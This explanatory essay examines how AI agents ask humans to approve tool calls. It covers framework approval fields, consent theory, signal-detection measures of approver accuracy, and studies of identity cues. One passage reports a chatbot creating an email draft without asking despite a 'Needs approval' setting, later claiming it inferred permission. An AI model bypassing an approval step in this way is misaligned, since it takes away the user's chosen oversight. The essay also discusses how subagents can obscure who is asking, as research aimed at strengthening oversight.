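# Asking a Human to Approve an AI Agent's Action: Context, Agent Identity and Framing

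## What an approval request contains and what makes an approval informed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and using tools. Besides replying with text, as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file, pay an invoice or run a command on a database. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values, or arguments, that the agent passes to it. The call's target is whatever it acts on or reaches, such as a file, a table, an account or the recipient of an email.

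Some tool calls do damage that is hard to reverse, so many products stop the agent before such a call and ask a person to approve it. This message is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the approver. How much protection this provides depends on the approver's answers. Adding a field to the request or using a softer verb may help approvers distinguish the actions they should allow from the ones they should refuse, or it may only make them more or less likely to approve any action. Researchers can't separate these effects if they measure only how often people approve.

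### From the pause to the resumption

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs an agent named records-helper with access to a live table of 12,000 customers. During a task, the model produces a call to a database tool that would delete 240 of the rows.

Most systems then follow much the same steps, which OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes in detail. The developer marks certain tools in advance as needing approval, either always or only when a call's arguments meet a condition. Just before a call would run, the software checks this rule. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the software adds it to a list of pending items instead of running it. At the end of the model's turn, the whole run pauses and the developer's application receives the list. The application asks a person about each item and marks it approved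 or rejected, and the run resumes from its saved state. Approved calls are executed. If a call is rejected, the model receives a rejection text and can plan a different step. The application can also apply a decision to all later calls to the same tool during the run.

Anthropic's agents wait indefinitely for an answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that hold a task for months or longer, though its sample code times out after seven days. Circumstances can change during a long wait, but the saved arguments stay the same. A command that matched 240 customers on Monday may match a different set on Friday, but the approver will still see the request as it was written on Monday.

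The approver may be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, a guide from the workflow software maker n8n, describes a setup in which a user can talk to the agent in one chat window while approval requests go to somebody else in Slack, who has not seen the conversation. A request can also come from an agent that the approver never dealt with. For example, when one agent uses another as a tool, OpenAI's kit passes the inner agent's requests up to the outer run.

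LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, which documents a widely used agent framework, lists four possible answers to an approval request: approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it, or reply in the tool's place. The guide also warns that if a developer writes a test to decide which calls need approval, the software runs that test again when the agent resumes. If the second test finds that the call doesn't need approval, the tool runs and the software ignores the person's answer, even if it was a rejection.

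### What frameworks hand to the approver

The approver sees the agent's request through an application. The framework gives the application a set of fields, and the application's developer decides which of them appear on the screen. A fact can therefore be missing because the framework didn't provide it or because the developer didn't display it.

OpenAI's sample question contains the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. LangChain's request contains the tool's name, the arguments and a stock description ("Tool execution requires approval") that the developer can replace, but it has no field for the agent's name. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* lists what its kit passes on as the tool's name, the tool's input and context, which consists of ready-made rules for skipping the question next time and a signal for cancelling. *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, from the agent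 platform Letta, also describes the request as including "context", but the items it lists are a tool name, arguments, two identifiers and a code for why the agent stopped. In Letta's example, a line of the model's reasoning arrives just before the request, as a separate message.

Pulumi, whose software manages cloud infrastructure, specifies its approval message in *AgentBackendEventUserApprovalRequest*. The message must include a source ("agent", "system" or "hybrid") and a text to show the user. It can also include the tool's name and line-by-line comparisons of old and new file text, including one version that shows only what changed since the last approval. It has no field for the tool's arguments or for which agent is asking.

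| Framework | Agent's name | Tool's name | Arguments | Text for the approver | File changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | the developer writes it | no separate field |
| LangChain | no | yes | yes | stock description, replaceable | no separate field |
| Anthropic | no | yes | yes | the developer writes it | inside the arguments of file tools |
| Letta | no | yes | yes | none | no separate field |
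| Pulumi | no | optional | no | required | optional |

None of the five has a named field for the user's original instruction, or for how much the call will affect. The second gap is easy to overlook, because a complete list of arguments looks like a complete description. In Letta's example a user asks for the deletion of all test data, and the request shows the exact command, `DELETE FROM test_data`. The number of records, 1,234, turns up only in the result, after someone has approved. LangChain's sample has the same hole. There the user's instruction is to archive old orders and then delete them, and the agent proposes two calls at once. One writes an archive file. The other deletes every order from before 2025, with no count. In the mode that the guide recommends for new agents, the two requests reach the approver separately and in no fixed order, so a person could approve the deletion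 before looking at the archive. (The archive in the sample holds one order, while the stand-in database tool reports 42 deleted rows. It is only demonstration code, but an approver would want to catch precisely that mismatch.)

Cloudflare advises developers to show users exactly what an action will do, "including all arguments". For a database command, the arguments alone don't show the effect, which also depends on what is in the table. Someone has to run a count to find out how many rows the command would affect.

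Gumloop, a company that lets people assemble agents without programming, shows approvers less. Its *Human in the loop* describes a card with the tool's name, what the agent is trying to do, and the key arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The company warns that the card leaves out some arguments and that approvers should also review the task context. The short card is reasonable for a sales manager who cannot read database commands, but it fails when it omits an argument the approver needed to see. All of these pages are manuals, and none reports a test of which layout leads to better decisions.

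Developers can also leave out fields that they do receive. One of Anthropic's code samples displays only that Claude wants to use a certain tool and the question "Allow this action?", although the program also has the arguments. The sample illustrates how a program returns an answer, and a fuller one in the same guide prints the command. Still, a developer in a hurry could copy the shorter one.

### Whether the question appears at all

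All this assumes that the agent stops and asks. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) checked whether commercial agents do. In late May and early June 2026, they examined five products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in ordinary chat, and ChatGPT in agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser. For each product, they made a new account, granted some access where the product allowed it (an experimental Gmail account for the chatbots, a folder for the desktop agents), and gave the agent tasks under each available setting. Then they withdrew the access and tried again.

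Four of the five asked the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT in ordinary chat was the strictest. It required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Agent mode was the least strict. It had no permission settings for the remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking, which ChatGPT could not do in an ordinary chat.

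The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call tagged as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but the researchers reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft harms nobody, but a user who had picked "Needs approval" would have expected to be asked. In Claude Cowork, users who had let it read or delete files in a folder could not revoke that permission within the app, and an old session kept its permissions when reopened. Codex users could have a second model handle approvals, but only by turning this on for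 every tool in the session.

The researchers observed products that change often and whose code they could not see. They also did not measure how well people answer the questions that appear. Their separate survey of 21 permission systems, nearly all from research papers, found that these leaned the opposite way from the products. Only three relied on asking users to judge actions as they came up. Twelve tried to spare users the work of specifying permissions, and five of those predicted permissions from context with no user settings. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

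### A bare request and a full one

Suppose records-helper does stop and ask Maria, a sales manager who gave it its task that morning, for approval. The request could take either of these forms.

| | Bare request | Full request |
|---|---|---|
| Question | OK to clean up old records? | Allow records-helper to delete 240 customer records? |
| Agent | | records-helper, run by the data team, working for Maria in sales |
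| Tool and command | | `execute_sql`: delete customers whose last order was before 2021 |
| Target | | the table `customers` in the live database |
| Extent | | 240 of 12,000 rows |
| Instruction | | "Clear out the customers we no longer need." |
| Earlier steps | | counted the matching rows; saved no copy |
| Reason the agent gives | | inactive customers distort the sales report |
| If Maria refuses | | the rows stay, and the agent goes on with the rest of the task |

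The bare request contains nothing false, since the records are old and deleting them is one way of cleaning up. But it is only one of several true descriptions of the deletion, and the same six words would also fit a harmless change to a test copy. They would fit overreach too, meaning an action that goes beyond the task the user assigned. If Maria had asked only for a list of inactive customers, the deletion would be overreach, but the request would read the same.

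The full request gives her details she can object to. She might know that two large accounts order once every six years, or notice that no copy exists and tell the agent to make one first. It is unclear whether real approvers use such fields. Nine rows take longer to read than one, and a tidy, official-looking table could make a bad request seem well prepared.

### Disclosure, understanding and the freedom to refuse

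Medicine and medical research have argued for decades about what makes consent valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine of informed consent became dominant in clinical practice over the 20th century, displacing an older trust that the doctor knew best. *The Belmont Report*, a foundational text of American research ethics, discusses consent under the headings of information, comprehension and voluntariness. *Informed Consent* takes a more detailed list from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, in which a person must be competent and free to decide, receive the material information and a recommendation, understand both, and then make a decision and authorize the plan.

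Three of these elements carry over well to approval requests. The first is disclosure, which means that the request, or something the approver can easily open from it, has to contain the facts that could change the answer. The second is understanding, since a database command gives no useful information to somebody who cannot read it. The third is freedom to refuse. In Gumloop's system, a person who gets certain requests by email or iMessage can approve by replying with one word but has to open Gumloop to decline, so refusing is possible but slower. If refusing would abandon a whole day's work, or if the product offers no way to refuse, a yes is little evidence of what the person wanted.

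The debate over informed consent bears on how much an approver has to understand. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, describe a standard view on which researchers must disclose information because valid consent requires participants to understand it. Studies of clinical trials often find poor understanding, so on this view many participants never validly consented. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue for separating the requirements for disclosure and understanding, so that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the other side ought to disclose. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If patients must understand what doctors tell them, malpractice is widespread. If no practical reform could produce that understanding, insisting on it would deprive people of valuable treatment.

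A middle standard is enough for approval requests. An approval is informed when the person giving it understands the facts that could have changed the answer. Maria needs to know that the table is live and that no copy exists, if either fact would have made her refuse, but she doesn't need to know what a tool call identifier is. A firm whose approvers cannot follow the requests can avoid Dougherty's dilemma in ways that a hospital may not be able to. It can send database requests to someone who understands them, or have the agent save the rows before deleting them.

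The analogy with medicine is limited because a patient consents to something that happens to her own body, and her consent can be valid even if her choice is foolish. Maria is deciding about 240 other people's records on behalf of an employer, so her answer should be right as well as informed.

### Two errors and two measures

An approver can approve an action that should have been refused (a wrong approval) or refuse one that should have been approved (a wrong refusal). An informed approver can still make either mistake. Maria may understand every field in the request and still misjudge which customers the firm needs. Conversely, someone who approves every request without reading it will be right whenever the agent is right.

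The two errors pull against each other. Someone who refuses everything never makes a wrong approval. So to find out whether a change to the request helped, a researcher needs two numbers, the approval rate for acceptable requests and the approval rate for unacceptable ones. A branch of psychology called signal detection theory turns these into a pair of measures. The first is discrimination, or how well approvers tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones:

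d′ = z(approval rate for acceptable requests) − z(approval rate for unacceptable requests)

The second is readiness to approve, or how inclined people are to say yes whatever the request:

c = −½ × [z(approval rate for acceptable requests) + z(approval rate for unacceptable requests)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means people approve both kinds of request equally often, and a higher d′ means they distinguish the two kinds better. A lower c means people approve requests more readily.

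Suppose that with the bare request people approve 90% of acceptable actions and 60% of unacceptable ones. The z-values of these rates are 1.28 and 0.25. Discrimination is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and c is −½ × (1.28 + 0.25), or about −0.77. This outcome is in the table with two other invented ones.

| Version of the request | Approve acceptable | Approve unacceptable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
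| Alarming wording | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Added field that people use | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The alarming wording halves wrong approvals but barely changes how well people tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. It makes them warier of every action, so they refuse 30% of acceptable actions, up from 10%. Reporting only the drop in wrong approvals would make the wording look like a success. The added field produces the same drop without the rise in refusals of acceptable actions.

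The number of wrong refusals the alarming wording adds for each wrong approval it prevents depends on how rare bad requests are. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unacceptable. The bare request then leads to 6 wrong approvals and 99 wrong refusals, and the alarming wording leads to 3 and 297. If the three prevented mistakes would have deleted customer tables, a firm might accept the 198 extra refusals, so a shift in c can be worthwhile even though it doesn't help people tell which requests are bad. Accuracy is also a poor measure when bad requests are rare, because a person who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right 99% of the time.

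Both measures require someone to decide beforehand which requests are acceptable, and in a case like Maria's two sensible people could disagree. Approvers must also see both acceptable and unacceptable requests. If an experiment includes only dangerous requests, researchers can count how many are stopped, but they cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the people who refused had spotted the danger or would have refused anything.

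## Approving an action under a description

Suppose that 3 of the 240 customers whom records-helper proposes to delete are still waiting for a refund. Both "remove inactive accounts" and "delete customers who have an open refund claim" are true descriptions of the deletion. Maria might approve it under the first description and reject it under the second, even though the same command would delete the same rows.

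Philosophers of action and of medical consent have supplied the parts of an argument about cases like this:

1. A person approves an action as somebody has described it to them.
2. One action has many true descriptions.
3. Approving an action under one description does not amount to approving it under every other.
4. So whoever chooses the description partly settles what the person has approved.

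The first premise comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who writes in *Some limits of informed consent* that consent is a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude towards a proposition, like belief or hope. A patient consents in the first instance to a proposition that describes what the surgeon will do. This is easy to accept for any approval given before the action. When Maria reads the request, there is no action yet for her to inspect, so she has only a description to go on.

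### One action or several

The second premise goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which she imagined a man pumping water into a house's supply in order to poison the people living there. He moves his arm, operates the pump, refills the supply and poisons the household. Anscombe counted these as one action, since in these circumstances moving his arm is operating the pump, which is refilling the supply, which is poisoning the household. Pfeifer (1989) quotes her answer at the start of *Actions and Other Events*, a book on the dispute over whether such cases involve one action or several. If the man had asked the household "May I top up your tank?", he would have described his action truthfully without mentioning the poisoning.

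People can know what they are doing under one description but not under another. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a university course page, gives Anscombe's example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. In Donald Davidson's best-known case, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action, which is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". An action can be redescribed in terms of its consequences, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. If the customer table holds the firm's only record of the three claims, then deleting the rows is also erasing the evidence of three debts. If records-helper never queried the claims, its request would leave them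 out even if nobody tried to mislead Maria.

Alvin Goldman rejected the second premise, holding that each description picks out a different action. In one of his arguments, a man shoots somebody dead. His pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that his killing the victim does. If the two have different effects, they can't be the same action. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a University of Notre Dame seminar handout, explains that defenders of the one-action view can reply that the killing consisted in pulling the trigger, so it is odd but true to say that the killing caused the gun to fire.

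The argument about approval holds on either view of how to count actions. If Goldman is right, removing inactive accounts and deleting refund claimants are two actions, and approving one is clearly not approving the other. If Anscombe and Davidson are right, there is only one deletion, and the argument needs the third premise to show why Maria's yes may not cover it under both descriptions.

### How far a yes extends

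Belief works the way the third premise requires. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that Cicero was a Roman and Tully was a Greek. O'Neill argues that consent is like belief in this respect. If I consent to one thing without seeing that it logically implies another, I need not have consented to the other. Likewise, if I consent to something without seeing what effects it will cause, I need not have consented to those effects.

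O'Neill's example is the scandal at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, so the hospital's defenders could say that the parents' consent had covered organs too. O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) gives a less dramatic case, in which a patient consents to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so has not consented to receiving the bad news.

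Taken strictly, this would justify unreasonable complaints. If Maria approves the deletion of 240 records, she can't fairly complain that she never approved deleting more than 200. She didn't consider that description, but she could have worked it out in a second. So knowing that approval need not carry over from one description to another isn't enough to determine which differences between descriptions give Maria a fair complaint.

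In a case from Dougherty, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something unannounced, as a surprise. Cameron agrees, and Taylor throws a punch. The punch was a surprise, but Cameron can reasonably say that it wasn't what they agreed to. Dougherty suggests that Cameron had a rough idea of what sort of thing a surprise would be, and that the consent covered things of that sort. Maria also has a rough idea of what an inactive account is. If everybody in her department uses "inactive" for customers with no unfinished business, her yes to "remove inactive accounts" didn't cover the three claimants, even though records-helper counted anyone who had not ordered since 2020. Whoever writes the request chooses the words but can't decide what Maria will take them to mean, which is one reason the conclusion includes the word "partly".

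### When the description leaves something out

Bioethicists broadly agree that lies about pertinent matters violate informed consent, and they hold that some true statements do too. *Informed Consent* describes one doctor who states a grim prognosis in obscure Latin to keep the patient hopeful, and another who uses Latin only to impress but can foresee that the patient won't understand. The second doctor resembles a developer who shows a sales manager a raw database command.

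Two accounts explain what is wrong with a yes obtained like this. According to O'Neill, consent to a description that is false, or "economical with the truth", may be misdirected, meaning that the person agreed to something other than what then happened. Dougherty faults the conduct of whoever asked. People who ask for consent often have a duty to help the other person decide well, and if they get a yes because they breached that duty, they can't use the yes to justify what they did.

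His medical case is loosely based on a 1958 Minnesota decision, *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hospital*. A physician doesn't mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile. The patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form and has the operation. The patient knew the surgeon would remove his prostate, but the physician can't appeal to the signature, because it resulted from the physician's silence.

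The two explanations lead to different conclusions when the missing fact would not have changed the patient's decision. If the patient didn't mind becoming sterile, O'Neill's account implies that he may still never have consented to sterilization. On Dougherty's account, he can complain that the physician took a negligent gamble with him, but not that the physician acted against his will. Dougherty's account seems the better guide to approval requests, because it doesn't imply that every unmentioned detail makes an approval defective.

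It also limits what the asker has to disclose. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to disclose the danger of radioactivity, because nobody knew about it. A researcher who knew about it in 2000 and kept quiet failed in that duty. If the refund claims are in a table that records-helper can read, the firm that built it has no good excuse for leaving them out. Leaving out a claim that a customer made by phone ten minutes ago, and that nobody has entered yet, is easier to excuse, as in the 1900 case.

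### Approving the act itself, and choosing not to know

When Maria clicks "Approve", she approves a deletion by releasing one saved command, which does the same thing to the database whichever description she read. But the firm also wants her click to show that somebody with authority agreed to the deletion, so it matters what she understood the deletion to be.

An approver can choose to give broad consent. In another of Dougherty's cases, a nurse tells a patient that the physician will insert a tube to take a biopsy. The patient is sure the nurse has made a mistake and the tube will carry a camera, but says that either is fine. The consent to the biopsy is valid even though the patient doesn't expect one. Maria could likewise answer, "Delete whoever matches, I don't mind who they are." Her consent would then cover the refund claimants, because she had widened the description herself.

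A more practical objection is that no request can list every fact. O'Neill agrees, since "descriptions can be expanded endlessly". In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) also argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always better. Long forms protect administrators from lawsuits, but they fail if patients start treating consent as ticking boxes. O'Neill would instead give people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent.

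For Maria, the first two could be a short summary and a link to the 240 names. Withdrawal is harder, because a deletion without a copy is as final as the appendix removal in O'Neill's example. If records-helper moved the rows to an archive for thirty days, Maria could change her mind when a claimant phoned, and an omission in the request would do less harm.

Some approvers will never open the link because they prefer to trust the asker without learning the details. Dougherty thinks their consent can still be valid if the asker has properly disclosed the information they choose not to read. Most people skip terms and conditions in the same way. He thinks consent can also be valid when patients try and fail to understand a risk, provided they accept the risk of going ahead anyway. For example, a patient may not understand what the side effects are but still know that they are likely and minor.

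These allowances don't justify the request to "remove inactive accounts". Maria can't have chosen to ignore a fact that nobody offered her, and nothing in the phrase suggests a risk she could have accepted. She can give up her own right to complain, but not that of the three people who are waiting for their money.

### Which facts the request has to include

*Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what doctors may not omit when they ask for a patient's consent. Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what others in their field customarily disclose. Under the reasonable-person standard, they must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. Under the individual standard, they must disclose whatever this particular patient would find pertinent, even if her idea of what is good for her is unreasonable. A narrower version of the individual standard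 requires only the facts that would have changed her decision.

The tests give different results for Maria. The judgments below are invented, but I think most readers would share them.

| Fact about the deletion | Do developers customarily show it? | Would a reasonable sales manager want it? | Would it have changed Maria's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact command | yes | perhaps not | no, she can't read it |
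| 3 customers have an open refund claim | no | yes | yes |
| Maria promised one customer that she would keep its record | no | no | yes |
| One of the rows is Maria's first ever customer | no | no | no, though she would like to know |

The professional standard does worst. Courts in the United States, England and Wales rely on it much less than they once did, partly because the profession has no settled convention about what to disclose and partly because courts have held that patients should decide what is relevant. It would do no better with software, because developers usually show the tool and its arguments. A firm that followed this custom would leave out the refund claims and have a defense for doing so.

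The individual test fits Maria best, and it matches the definition of informed approval as understanding the facts that could have changed the answer. But whoever writes the request has to do so before knowing what she cares about, and her promise to a customer may not be written down anywhere. The test is also hard to apply afterwards. Once the firm is in a dispute because of the deletion, Maria has a strong reason to say that she would have refused, and she may sincerely believe it.

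The reasonable-person standard is the most practical of the three because a developer can apply it in advance, but the developer has to decide who the reasonable person is. A database administrator would want to see the command and know whether a backup exists, while a sales manager would ask which customers' records would be deleted.

Some philosophers require the person to understand less. Gopal Sreenivasan, whose view Dougherty discusses, holds that patients need to grasp only what consent means and a basic description of what they will undergo, such as injections. But because of the accordion effect, the same operation can be described as "removing your prostate" or "making you sterile", and nothing in the operation determines which description is basic.

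Dougherty also reports Tom Walker's proposal for choosing which descriptions of a procedure a patient must understand. The patient must understand each description of the procedure as something that would be wrong to do without specific consent. Sterilizing people without their specific consent is wrong, so the prostate patient has to know about the sterility. A firm could turn this into a list of actions that always need separate approval, such as destroying the only record of a debt. Somebody would have to write the list, and it would not include Maria's private promise.

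*Informed Consent* summarizes a less demanding answer from Neil Manson and O'Neill, who hold that ready access to the information, in case patients suspect something, is enough to deter abuse and restore trust. That standard is too weak for the deletion, because "remove inactive accounts" gives Maria no reason to be suspicious and so no reason to look.

None of these tests was designed to help people tell good actions from bad ones, and a fact can pass one of them without helping Maria do so. "Remove inactive accounts" describes a deletion that strands three refund claims as accurately as one that strands none, so she could read it carefully and still not know which she was approving. If every request gave the number of open claims, even when it was zero, the requests for these two deletions would differ.

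## The name of the agent that asks

In the full version of records-helper's request, the row for the agent reads "records-helper, run by the data team, working for Maria in sales". Its parts help Maria answer different questions.

The agent's name is the same on every request records-helper makes, whether the agent is doing its job or overreaching. The name can help Maria notice a request from the wrong agent, but it can't help her tell which of the right agent's requests are bad.

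### Five facts behind one field

| What the field may contain | Example | Question it helps Maria answer |
|---|---|---|
| Display label | records-helper | Which agent does this appear to be? |
| Verified identifier | an ID that the firm's login system has checked | Is it really that agent? |
| Role | removes outdated customer records | Is this the kind of thing it should be doing? |
| Operator or vendor | the data team; the company that sold the software | Who can stop it, and who answers for it? |
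| Person it acts for | Maria in sales | Whose task is this? |

A display label is easy to read, but it is whatever text the developer typed in, so it doesn't prove which agent is asking. A verified identifier is one that another system has checked, for instance by testing whether the agent holds the real records-helper's secret key. It may be a forty-character string that Maria couldn't recognize, so the application has to check the identifier and then show her the label that belongs to it.

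Even for familiar devices, companies sometimes show users technical identifiers instead of recognizable names. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2024) collected 72 emails that online services send after somebody signs in to an account. Some identified a phone as "SM-S908B/DS" instead of a Samsung Galaxy S22, and four included the raw technical string that identifies the browser.

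Of the facts in the table, only the role can expose a bad request from the right agent. If an agent that removes outdated records asks to pay an invoice, Maria can see the mismatch without knowing anything about invoices. But a role such as "assistant" is too broad to reveal such a mismatch.

The operator runs the agent and can switch it off, and the vendor made or sold it. Maria would call the data team about a wrong deletion, and the data team might then call the vendor. Naming the person the agent acts for matters most when the approver is someone else, such as a colleague in Slack who never saw the conversation. If four sales managers use records-helper, that colleague needs to know which of them wanted the rows deleted.

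### When a subagent asks under its parent's name

A subagent is an agent that does part of a task for another agent, its parent. In Gumloop, when a subagent working in the background needs approval, the approval card appears in the parent's chat under the heading "Background subagents", and the parent keeps working. The company tells approvers to check which subagent has paused, but the agent's name isn't on its list of what the card includes.

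Suppose records-helper hands the job of finding duplicate customers to address-checker, a subagent run by an outside company. Address-checker then proposes to upload 240 names and addresses to that company's server. Maria sees "Allow records-helper to upload customers.csv?" and assumes the data team's own agent is moving a file within the firm.

If the request appears under the parent's name, the label, role and operator in the agent row belong to another program. Only "working for Maria" is still true. Verification wouldn't catch the error, because the request did come through the real records-helper, whose credentials would pass.

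Maria's mistake can still matter after the upload. Gumloop's card has a checkbox, "Don't ask again for this tool", which stores the approver's preference for that tool on the agent and applies it to later calls. If Maria ticks such a box, she also approves future uploads while mistaken about which agent is making them. If the addresses leak, the data team will start by looking for the fault in records-helper.

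There are still reasons to use the parent's name. The data team chose address-checker and should answer for what it does. A parent may also start twenty short-lived subagents called worker-1 to worker-20, names that would mean nothing to Maria. If they all run the data team's software with the same access as records-helper, the parent's name is enough. She needs the subagent's name when it has a different operator or access that its parent lacks. The request could then read "address-checker, run by an outside company, called by records-helper for Maria".

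Software can already record such a chain. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a user in another program. Since 2020, it has had a format for a digital pass that names both the user and the program acting for them, with earlier programs in the chain nested inside. Developers still have to display the chain on the screen.

### Making people look at a publisher's name

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) provides older evidence, from software installation, on whether people use a name when they have one. The researchers hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to review three games on outside websites, and secretly ran the third site themselves. That site displayed an imitation Windows dialog for installing Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in supposedly needed to run the site. Some people saw "Microsoft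 Corporation" as the publisher and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog, which came in twelve versions. The plain version listed the publisher on an ordinary line, and another printed the name in yellow on black. The more intrusive versions blocked the install button until the person completed a task, such as dragging the mouse across the publisher's name or retyping it. The table shows four of the twelve versions, with d′ and c calculated from the published counts.

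| Version | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Could not identify "Miicr0s0ft" afterwards | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 55 of 87 (63%) | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| Yellow on black | 71 of 110 (65%) | 37 of 94 (39%) | 51 of 94 (54%) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Moving highlight, then drag across | 62 of 92 (67%) | 30 of 95 (32%) | 44 of 95 (46%) | 0.93 | 0.01 |
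| Retype the name | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 37 of 96 (39%) | 0.70 | 0.11 |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake plug-in almost as often as the genuine one, even though the name was on the screen. Each of the other three versions cut installations of the fake by roughly half or a little less, while people installed the genuine plug-in at about the same rate as with the plain dialog. This suggests that people mostly got better at telling the two apart. The ranking among the three versions is much less certain because the groups were small. Retyping also took people the most time.

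People can pay attention to a name as they retype it and still install the program. Of the 31 people who typed out "Miicr0s0ft" and went ahead with the installation, 23 could later pick the name from a list, so they had taken in the odd spelling. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that they had antivirus software and felt safe. An approver can likewise read "address-checker" carefully and still not know that it is an outside company's program.

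The experiment made a suspicious name easier to notice, because the warning sign was in the spelling. Nothing looks wrong about "address-checker", so Maria could object only if she knew which agents should be working on her task.

### Taking company names out of the browser

Web browsers provided a much larger test of whether people notice when a name is missing. A website's owner could pay for an Extended Validation certificate, which an outside authority issued only after spending days or weeks checking the company's legal identity. Most browsers then displayed the company's legal name next to the web address. A fraudulent copy of the site was not supposed to be able to display that name, so a missing name could warn visitors.

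*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Google hid these names from 1% of the people using Chrome's standard release and kept them for a comparison group of the same size. Over two weeks in January 2019, people submitted forms on 43.45% of page visits with the name showing and 43.49% without it. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, they accepted 55.52% of the time with the name and 55.91% without it. People who didn't see the name left pages no sooner than those who did. Among the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, one had fewer visits when the name was hidden, 14.31 per person compared with 18.57, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

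Every site in the experiment was genuine, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. But hiding the name reproduced what a visitor would see on a perfect copy of a bank's site that lacked the bank's certificate. If people enter their card details on the real site with or without the name, its absence is unlikely to stop them on the copy. The figures also provide no evidence that the name made people more willing to enter card details on sites that had it.

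Bravo-Lillo and colleagues got people to use a name that was displayed, while Chrome's users would have had to notice that a name was missing, which is harder. Maria would face the same difficulty if an approval request showed a "verified" mark beside some agents and nothing beside the rest. The application could instead label the rest "unknown agent", or block their requests until somebody has looked into them. Thompson and colleagues similarly recommend that browsers show active warnings when a site's identity looks suspicious.

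Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that version 77 would move the company name into a panel behind the lock icon because the name did not protect users as intended. Hofmann (2019) announced a similar move for Firefox 70 in *Intent to Ship*.

### Approving a sign-in

An agent's approval request is most like an everyday phone prompt that asks a user to approve or deny a sign-in to their account. Attackers who have stolen a password can trigger these prompts, hoping that the user will tap "Approve". Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, wrote for Microsoft that about 1% of users accept a simple request like this on the first try.

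To give context, Microsoft added the name of the app and the approximate location of the sign-in to its messages. It also required the person to read a two-digit number off the sign-in screen and type it into the phone. Weinert says the two changes together "eliminated" such attacks in trials with customers. He gives no figures, and because his claim covers both changes, it doesn't show what the app's name contributed.

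*Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) measured approvals of genuine and false requests. The researchers had 20 people each complete 32 sign-ins in a laboratory. The requests gave the location and network address of the computer signing in. In half the sessions, requests for somebody else's sign-in arrived alongside the participant's own. The researchers counted a session as a failure if the participant approved any false request.

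| Type of request | Sessions in which people approved it |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 98.4% |
| False, with a different location and address | 68.2% |
| False, with matching details | 98.7% |

When the details differed, people approved fewer false requests than genuine ones, although 9 of the 20 participants approved the false ones every time and only 4 never did. When the details matched, they gave people no way to tell the requests apart, and people approved at the same rate as before. The study was small, and its participants were mostly young and comfortable with technology. The researchers had also advised them to check the details, which made them more likely to do so than they would be when busy. Even so, only 15% said they had always checked.

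I think expectation explains most of the gap between Weinert's 1% and the 68.2% in the laboratory, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different people and different systems. An unexpected request is suspicious whatever it contains, but Jubur's participants had just tried to sign in and were waiting for one. Maria is usually expecting a request too. She gave records-helper a task that morning and expects questions from it, so a request with roughly the right name on it will look like the one she was waiting for.

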